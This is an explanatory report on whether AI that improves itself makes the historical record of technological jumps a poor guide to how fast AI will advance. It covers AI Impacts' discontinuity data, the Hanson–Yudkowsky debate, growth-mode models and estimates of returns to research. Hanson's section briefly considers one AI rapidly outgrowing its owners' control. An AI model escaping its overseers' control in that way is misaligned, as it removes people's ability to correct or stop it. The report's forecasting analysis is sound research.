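# Does recursive self-improvement make historical base rates of technological discontinuity irrelevant to AI?

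## The question and where it came from

Progress in artificial intelligence could continue along its past trend, or it could at some point leap far above it. Some forecasters judge the chance of a leap by looking at other technologies. Their argument has three steps:

1. Advances worth many decades of ordinary progress, arriving all at once, are rare in the history of technology.
2. AI is a technology.
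3. So an advance of that size, arriving all at once, is unlikely in AI.

The usual objection is that AI does not belong with the technologies in the historical record. Engineers designed better steam engines, but those engines did not make the engineers smarter. An AI system that can do engineering can work on AI, and its improved successor can do the same work better. The best-known defender of this objection is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human brains of essentially constant design have carried out all technological progress so far.

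Anyone who objects to the base-rate argument has to show that recursive self-improvement affects how large or how sudden AI's advances will be. Pointing out that AI is unusual is not enough, because every technology was new in some respect when it arrived, and the argument claimed only that a discontinuity has a low probability.

### Base rates and the outside view

The three-step argument applies a general forecasting method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped make famous. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, wrote that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Their standard example came from Kahneman's own working life, and he later retold it at length in *Beware the ‘inside view’*.

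In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, each member privately wrote down how long the team would need to finish a draft. The answers clustered around two years, and none was above two and a half. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the team slightly below average. His own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, because until Kahneman asked, he had never connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for this one. The book took eight more years, and the Ministry of Education never used it.

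The two-year estimates came from an *inside view*, a forecast based on a model of how the case at hand works. The team knew how many chapters it had planned and how long the first ones had taken. Fox's answer about the other teams gave an *outside view*, a forecast based on the record of similar cases rather than the details of this one. Those teams were the *reference class*, the set of past cases used for the forecast. The *base rate* is how often something happened in that set, and here the base rate of failure was 40 percent.

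Kahneman attached two conditions to the method. The first is that the base rate is a starting point. Someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York City should guess the average height of women there, then raise the guess after learning that her son plays center for his school's basketball team. Similarly, a person could accept the historical base rate for sudden jumps and then revise it upward because AI can work on AI. Calling the base rate irrelevant is a stronger claim, because it denies that the record gives even a starting point. The second condition is that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer only "if the reference class is properly chosen". Fox's class was easy to choose because the other teams were doing nearly the same job. Nobody has a comparable list of past technologies that did research on themselves.

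### A jump and a faster trend

People who argue about "sudden" progress in AI often confuse two events. A *discontinuity* is a single advance that puts a measure well above its past trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same advance would have taken at the previous rate of progress. Ten years counts as a moderate discontinuity and a hundred years as a large one. A *change of growth rate* is a lasting rise in the speed of progress, with or without a discontinuity.

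Suppose some measure of performance stands at 100 and has been gaining 2 points a year. In year 3 something happens.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 124 |
| Discontinuity only | 100 | 102 | 104 | 146 | 148 | 150 | 164 |
| Change of growth rate only | 100 | 102 | 104 | 110 | 116 | 122 | 164 |

In the discontinuity row, the measure gains 42 points in year 3 instead of the 2 expected from the old trend. The extra 40 points equal 20 years of progress at the old rate, so this is a 20-year discontinuity. Progress then returns to 2 points a year. In the bottom row, the measure starts gaining 6 points a year and continues at that rate. Each year adds only 4 extra points, or two years of progress at the old rate, which is far too little for AI Impacts to list. But by year 12 the bottom row has caught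 up with the discontinuity row, and its lead grows every year after that.

A large enough change in the rate of progress can also produce discontinuities, depending on how often progress is measured. If the measure went from gaining 2 points a year to gaining 100, the first annual reading would be 49 years ahead of the old trend. Monthly readings would each show a lead of only about four years. A discontinuity and a change of rate can also occur together. AI Impacts found that the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, beat the trend in airspeed records by 19 years in 1956, and that the records afterward rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16.

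A count of past discontinuities is direct evidence about whether AI progress will jump, but much weaker evidence about whether it will speed up and stay fast, which is the more natural result of a feedback loop.

### Recursive self-improvement

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. People use the term loosely. The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found "self-improvement" applied to everything from a model that revises its own answer to systems that conduct AI research. This report is concerned with the recursive part. *ReSI* (2026) uses computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between a system that improves within a fixed algorithm and one in which each new version is better at improving later versions. For example, a program that tunes its own settings gets better at its task, but not necessarily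 at tuning.

One form of recursive self-improvement is a system that rewrites itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the strictest design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove that the change is beneficial. Working programs don't require this proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which *ReSI* covers, edits its own code and tests each edit on coding benchmarks. Such programs mainly get better at coding and research tasks.

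In the other form, AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They write the training code, run experiments and judge the results, and no system has to change its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. AI may do only part of this work. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count an AI that creates or selects training data for the next generation of models as a case of recursive self-improvement, and think this is plausibly happening already.

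AI companies now observe this second form, AI doing AI research, in their own work, though humans still take part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company, which makes the Claude models, places agents that build and train their own successors at an unspecified future date. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding agent. OpenAI has published its own account of how its researchers use coding agents. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that this account used the abbreviation RSI without spelling it out, and joked that the term was OpenAI's "new AGI" (Willison 2026).

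The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the loop, however. A laboratory could hand nearly all its programming to AI and advance no faster if a shortage of computing power or good ideas was holding it back. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between agents that make the products of research more efficient, such as a cheaper way to train a model, and agents that make the research process itself more efficient. The loop is self-reinforcing only in the second case.

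### How the dispute developed

The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than the dispute over base rates. It goes back at least to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". This process is closer to automated research than to a program editing itself. Good gave no rate or timescale in the passage, so he left open whether the explosion would be a jump or an acceleration. Genewein and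 colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff with first raising, in 1985, the possibility that AI self-improvement would produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger.

The argument about history took shape in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky then shared with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson posted an "outside view" of the coming transition in June, and the two debated at length late in the year. Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

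Six days later Hanson listed what he took to be the common ground. Both men thought that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, and that long-term historical trends were suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so", so they were closer than their later reputations might imply. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. That scenario is narrower than a discontinuity in AI because it also requires one system to leave all the others behind, so a person could expect a jump in what AI can do and still agree with Hanson.

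Yudkowsky argued in the debate that the outside view fails when the underlying causes change, and that forecasters should then reason about the causes and settle for loose, qualitative conclusions. The 2013 report restated the issue as *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, or how much further improvement a system gets by using its improved ability to improve itself. It also drew on the *Lucas critique*, an argument from economics that an observed regularity may fail once the causes that produced it change. Yudkowsky distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general speedup of the economy, which Hanson had already modeled. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson answered that past transitions in growth give a "useful if weak" prior, and that the ability of AIs to redesign their own minds, though new, seems unlikely to cause an explosion by itself.

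Those two had argued mostly over a few large transitions, such as the arrival of farming and industry. AI Impacts looked for jumps in particular technologies, including ships, bridges, explosives and chess programs. It first published its investigation in February 2015 and last revised it substantially in April 2020. By then it had found ten events that each clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. The group wanted a baseline for AI that could then be adjusted using evidence specific to AI, which is a more modest use of the record than the three-step argument makes.

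Hanson preferred the outside view and still expected rapid change. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, he predicted a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, probably caused by machine intelligence. If it followed the pattern of those two, he wrote, the world economy would go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling in somewhere between a week and a month. His reference class was past changes in the growth rate of the whole economy. The same method makes a jump in AI look improbable when the reference class is jumps in single technologies.

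## What the historical record of technology shows

Most of the evidence on jumps in single technologies comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers set out to find such jumps. Their search method limits what anyone can infer about AI from the number they found.

### How AI Impacts measured a discontinuity

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came from friends and readers, others from a bounty the group offered or from image searches for steep graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for a measure with a usable history, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then took each new data point in the series and went through four steps:

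1. Find the previous data point and the rate of progress up to then.
2. Work out how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate.
3. Subtract the years that actually passed.
4. List the result as a discontinuity if it exceeds ten years, and as a large one if it exceeds a hundred.

In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its trend all at once has no discontinuity.

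Old records are often patchy, and a new point can land far from the trend just because nobody knows the trend well. The series on book production, for example, has gaps of fifty or a hundred years between points. So a researcher also used personal judgment, without a formula, to decide whether each discontinuity was a clear break from a well-established trend, and the group called those that passed *robust*. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, expected that more careful work might change one or two entries on the list of large robust events, but would have been surprised to see it gain or lose more than three.

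### What the search found

The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. These came from 63 events, since one event can break several trends at once. Only 20 of the 88 were robust. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both robust and larger than a century:

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
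| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
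| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a new principle causing a jump. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. Early atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a recently discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material to work. Grace also cites the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which was presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

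The transatlantic flight of 1919 turned years of steady improvement in aircraft into a sudden jump in the record for crossing speed. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the record ocean liner of 1909, but it could not stay in the air for the 1,600 miles of the crossing. Planes then got faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none had the range. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the trip in a modified bomber, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone following the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted this jump. Grace thinks the jump made by the missile in 1957 was predictable too, because rockets were gaining speed faster than planes and had to be very fast to cross an ocean at all.

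A jump like the one in 1919 could easily happen in AI. If companies can't leave a job to AI systems until the systems are reliable enough, steady improvement below that level will have little visible effect, and then AI could quickly take over a lot of work. A forecaster would see a discontinuity in the amount of work done by AI but not in its reliability.

The choice of measure mattered a lot in other cases too. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion. Jumps were most common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. Grace counted 4.6 discontinuities per trend in the 16 measures of this kind and 0.7 in the other 22. If AI is similar, a score on one narrow skill is more likely to jump than a broad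 measure of how useful the systems are.

The researchers checked only two trends in AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. One was the accuracy of image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet made a famous advance in the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, though that trend covered just two years. The other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend, in 2008, stands out on the graph.

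These results are weaker evidence against sudden progress than they look, because a jump measured in years of progress seems small in a fast-moving field. Suppose a new system is ten times better than the last one on some measure. That is more than 300 years of progress if the measure had been doubling every century, but only a little over three years if it had been doubling every year, and AI Impacts would not list the second jump. Users would notice a tenfold improvement in either case.

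### What the counts can support

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts describes figures like this as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends have discontinuities, since people suggested these technologies because they looked discontinuous. The 32 percent also covers the whole period examined for each trend, often centuries. The average chance of such a discontinuity in a trend was about 0.1 percent per year, or roughly 1 percent per decade.

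But the annual figure is biased downward by the length of the records, some of which go back thousands of years, while most of the discontinuities happened after 1800. Modern technologies may therefore jump more often than 0.1 percent a year suggests, even if the selection of cases pushes the figure up. Grace concluded that large discontinuities were more common than the group had first thought, "though still not that common". They accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend.

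Nuño Sempere tried to get around the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had probably not been thinking about discontinuities. Sempere quickly judged whether each had involved a discontinuity. Nineteen seemed to have, and 13 more might have. Sempere rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust discontinuity, the share falls to 4 in 50, which Sempere rounded to 10 percent.

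That is about a third of AI Impacts' figure, and one would expect a less selective sample to give a lower figure. But most of the difference comes from the assumed one-third, which was a guess, and Sempere measured no trends. The two studies also counted different things. Some of Sempere's entries were whole fields, such as aviation, which contain many trends, any of which might jump.

Sempere then used the estimate as a baseline, as AI Impacts had intended for its own, and updated it on what was already known about AI. Sempere raised the chance of a large robust discontinuity from 10 percent to about 30 percent, and the annual chance, if AI was going to have one at all, from 1 percent to 2 percent. Sempere admitted that this adjustment followed no particular principle, and added that one could argue the numbers hold only while humans do the research.

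### The effect of the chosen curve

Whether a point is far above trend depends on what shape the trend is assumed to have. AI Impacts assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed something else. Its study of warships shows that the result can depend heavily on this assumption.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the Royal Navy's largest line-of-battle ships from 1637 to 1876. Against a straight line that later becomes an exponential, the ships' tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years, and their weight has six. The largest discontinuity is HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled ship of 1860 whose tonnage was 77 years ahead of the trend. But a hyperbola also fits the data well, and against it neither tonnage nor weight has a discontinuity of more than ten years.

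The hyperbola in question is

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3),

where c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. Rearranged, this means that 1/tonnage³ falls along a straight line. The line reaches zero in about 1869, and at that point the tonnage is infinite. On this curve, ships of every size were due by 1869, so a ship built in 1860 could be at most nine years early. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship, goes from 416 years ahead of the exponential to 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, which is as far ahead as any ship could have been in 1858.

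The hyperbola fit earlier ships better than it predicted later ones. It implied that ships would become infinitely large in 1869, but about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. Still, someone who noticed in 1850 that growth was accelerating would have been much less surprised by the *Warrior* than someone who extended an exponential.

The same problem would arise with AI if it began to improve itself, because a feedback loop can make growth faster than exponential. AI Impacts' usual method could then find repeated discontinuities in a smooth curve. Information technology may already have been growing faster than exponentially for a long time. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tests six historical series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. It rejects exponential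 growth in all six, but not growth with ever shorter doubling times.

### Lasting changes in the rate of progress

Airspeed was not the only measure in which AI Impacts found that progress sped up and stayed fast:

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years |
| Brightest artificial light | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year |
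| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |

Book production accelerated after the invention of the printing press, and progress in superconductors accelerated after the 1986 discovery that certain ceramics can superconduct. Researchers tried similar materials, and within two years the record temperature for superconductivity had risen from around 30 kelvin to around 125. The land speed record rose much faster with jet-propelled cars, but it never got more than ten years ahead of a straight line through its whole history.

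Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a discontinuity is a sign that more fast progress may follow.

Some of the overlap comes from the method. When a trend sped up, the researchers generally waited until the third point before treating the faster pace as the new normal. They compared the first fast points with the old, slow trend, so these could qualify as discontinuities. They compared later points with the new trend, so these usually did not qualify, however far ahead of the old trend they were. The list of discontinuities can therefore include the start of an acceleration and leave out most of the progress that followed. For judging whether AI progress will speed up permanently, 15 in 38 is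 more relevant than 12 in 38, although both figures come from the same hand-picked set of trends.

### Hanson's growth modes

In the growth of the whole world economy, which Hanson used for his outside view, single inventions hardly show up. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, he noted that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no particular technology left much of a mark on the figures. The changes he cares about are much rarer. He divides human history into three eras, or growth modes, each with its own typical doubling time:

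| Era | Time to double | Speedup over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

The figures for hunters and farmers describe population, which Hanson treats as a rough stand-in for output. If the next transition brings a similar speedup, the economy would grow 60 to 250 times as fast as it does now, and its doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. That is somewhat longer than the week to a month that Hanson forecast in the essay.

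Hanson estimated when the next transition would come by counting doublings. The economy doubled about nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era. By 2008 it had doubled ten times in the industrial era, so by that standard a transition was already overdue. Hanson also considered a much earlier era, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. If the industrial era also lasts 16 doublings, the next transition should come by about 2075.

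The obvious weakness is that the table has only two transitions, and the forecast changes a good deal depending on how one describes them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two models to the same two million years of estimates. The one he preferred has three modes and joins each pair with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x and y are the output of the old mode and the new one. The larger a is, the more sudden the switch. In this model the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the transition to it is so gradual that it does not begin to dominate until 2020. Applying the earlier speedups to 6.3 years gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

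Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but his other model gives a much wider range. That model adds up four exponentials and splits the industrial revolution into two steps, with a mode that doubled every 58 years before the current one. Because the smaller steps then also count as transitions, the next doubling time could be anything from less than three weeks to four years. Hanson's preferred model also did worse when he tested both on data up to 1900. It predicted 22-fold economic growth by 2000 and the other predicted 35-fold, while the true figure was 37-fold. The economy has not since moved toward doubling every 6.3 years. By the estimates of David Roodman, an economist then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, it took from 2000 to 2019 to double once.

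Roodman doubts that history needs separate modes at all. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating curve with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. Leaving out the shocks and some smaller terms, the model is

growth rate = s × yᴮ,

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. On this view the agricultural and industrial revolutions are ripples on one long curve, and output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047.

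Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He does not expect infinite output, but thinks the economy could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He also acknowledges that the curve fits recent history poorly, since American output per person has grown steadily at about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. In a well-known earlier case of taking such a curve too literally, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population in 1960 and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

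The forecasts from single technologies and from the world economy are hard to reconcile. If output doubled every month, it would grow as much in one year as it would in 180 years at the present rate. That would be a large discontinuity in annual data by AI Impacts' definition. A forecaster starting from the record of single technologies would give such an event about one chance in a thousand each year, while one starting from Hanson's growth modes would expect it within about a century.

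## Whether the record carries over to systems that improve themselves

Both forecasts assume that a past pattern will continue, either the frequency of jumps or the spacing of growth modes. Yudkowsky's objection applies to both. Humans did the research behind every technology in either record, and he doubts that the patterns will hold once AI systems do the research instead.

### The Lucas critique

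The objection has a precedent in economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized how other economists used the Phillips curve. The curve showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by tolerating more inflation. But the data came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When the Fed gave that up to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas's remedy was to model what a new policy would leave unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and to work out the policy's effects from there.

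Yudkowsky made the same criticism of forecasts that extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed the law continuing at its usual pace even after $1,000 could buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this got the causes backwards, because chips improve through the work of engineers, who have always thought at the same speed. Faster engineers should produce faster progress. A mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. It could spend one and a half million years of thought on the next chip in 18 months, so it would be odd if it still needed the full 18 months.

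He then worked out what would happen if the researchers ran on the chips they were designing. Suppose that a doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of the researchers' own time, and that they move to the new chips after each doubling:

| Doubling | Researchers' speed | Calendar months needed | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 2× | 9 | 27 |
| 3rd | 4× | 4.5 | 31.5 |
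| 4th | 8× | 2.25 | 33.75 |

The total approaches 36 months, at which point the chips are infinitely fast. If the researchers' speed rises continuously instead of in steps, the total is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 26 months.

Yudkowsky doubted that the real curve would have even roughly this shape before it reached physical limits. But he did believe that progress would be much faster than it is now, because otherwise chips would have to become much harder to improve just when AI took over the research. The example leaves out the factories and experiments that chipmaking also requires, and faster thinking does not speed up physical steps such as concrete setting. This is one reason Yudkowsky expected an AI to begin by improving its own software.

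### Choosing a reference class

Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes the outside view seems to pick a different reference class. Kurzweil compared the arrival of superintelligent AI with Moore's law, and Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry. An online commenter grouped the prediction with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of 0 percent. Yudkowsky wrote that people in this position end up keeping their own reference class and refusing to argue further.

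He accepted that the outside view works well for something like Christmas shopping, because this year's shopping is much like last year's. He expected it to work less well for a new thing that differs from all the old cases more than they differ from one another, and he took the disagreement over reference classes as a sign that AI is such a thing. People also disagree about causal models, he admitted, and complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. But he thought two people with different models could at least check the parts of each model against evidence.

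It is still hard to choose the right reference class. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses software engineering as his comparison. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects the same of AI research by default, and predicts that even full automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs will bring no discontinuity. Software engineering is a much closer comparison than ships or bridges. However, most of the software those companies write doesn't improve the AI that wrote it, so the comparison covers automation but not the feedback from self-improvement.

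Yudkowsky still wanted to use the historical record. He listed a dozen or so growth curves, from chess programs to the evolution of human ancestors, and pointed out that they had very different shapes. Each shape had its causes, and he wanted a single causal model that could account for all of them. He thought it was a mistake to treat AI's growth curve as a random draw from this list, which is roughly what a base rate of jumps does.

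### Hanson's replies

Hanson thought this was where people go wrong. "It is easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms", he wrote during the debate. He wanted people to test new concepts on familiar cases, where there is plenty of data, before applying them to something as remote as superintelligence. Yudkowsky's argument relied on a curve describing how hard chips are to improve, and nobody had measured that curve.

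Hanson also predicted that people would make excuses for treating AI as an exception, as they had for the dot-com economy. That is a fair warning, though his own history of economic growth contains exceptions. A forecast that extended the farming era's growth rate into the nineteenth century would have been far too low.

Robin Hanson uses a story about an imaginary company, UberTool, to argue that tools have long helped to make better tools without letting any company take over the world. Engineers can't design a modern chip without computers, so the historical pace of Moore's law already includes some feedback from chips to chip design. Yudkowsky answers that people remained an essential part of the process and never got any faster. Past feedback was partial, and it isn't obvious how much we can infer from it about a process that no longer needs people.

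Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover also come from his view of intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, most of them fairly specific, which improve through many small steps. Recent AI research gives this some support. Genewein and colleagues report that AI algorithms have become more efficient largely through many incremental changes, with a smaller contribution from breakthroughs.

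In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) put the chance that one AI would rapidly outgrow its owners' control at much less than 1 percent. He reasoned that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are all rare, so a technology with all three features would be rarer still. But there is little doubt now that AI has the second feature, broadly improving abilities. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that have written mathematical proofs, moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. A forecaster today therefore only has to estimate how likely the other two features are.

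Hanson still expected rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a post in which he writes that a second transition, to an even faster growth mode, might plausibly follow within a year or two of the one he expects AI to cause.

### Whether the feedback would build up gradually

A person can accept that AI will speed up AI research and still expect no jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will have one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one will already have sped up research a little, so its successor will arrive when progress is already faster. Weak versions of this feedback loop seem to exist now. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help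 from AI.

AI Impacts uses similar reasoning against the idea that copying the first human-level AI onto millions of machines at once would cause a jump. Each copy would replace a program that was only slightly worse, as happens when people install a new audio player.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also considers recursive self-improvement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The group noted that a feedback loop would not strictly produce a discontinuity, but could look much like one if growth became fast enough soon enough. It was unconvinced that this would happen, arguing that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate events.

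This is another base-rate argument, with feedback loops as the reference class, although AI Impacts gives no count of them. AI Impacts also says the case for an explosion would be strong if there were a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or a quantitative model, built on current relationships, that implied very fast growth. Economists have a standard model that can be adapted for this purpose.

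### When feedback speeds progress up

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. The model is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well extra effort turns into extra progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and λ is lower if they get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly research gets harder as the software improves. At β = 0 it never gets harder.

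While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it, R rises in proportion to A, because better software means more or better researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β

is greater than 1. This r, the *returns parameter*, is also the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

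Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the results are as follows:

| β | r | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 |

The top row has the same pattern as Yudkowsky's chip example, which left out diminishing returns. AI is improving AI in the bottom row too, but each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last. So we can't tell from the feedback loop alone whether progress will speed up.

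### Estimates of r

If research effort and software have both grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year, so r is about 4. Forethought warns readers to be especially cautious about this estimate.

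Better estimates exist for particular fields, most of them from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought adjusted for improvements that these figures miss, including new abilities. Its best guess for AI software is about 1 to 4.

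Forethought then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because the estimates come from years when the supply of computing power was growing quickly. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, so if the supply stopped growing, a million AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought thinks they could find ways around this. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Another obstacle is that training a new model can take months. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion more than prevent one, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs.

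A range of 0.5 to 2 includes both acceleration and slowdown, so the model meets only part of AI Impacts' request. But progress that slows could still start very fast. Forethought estimates that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that a sudden abundance of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year.

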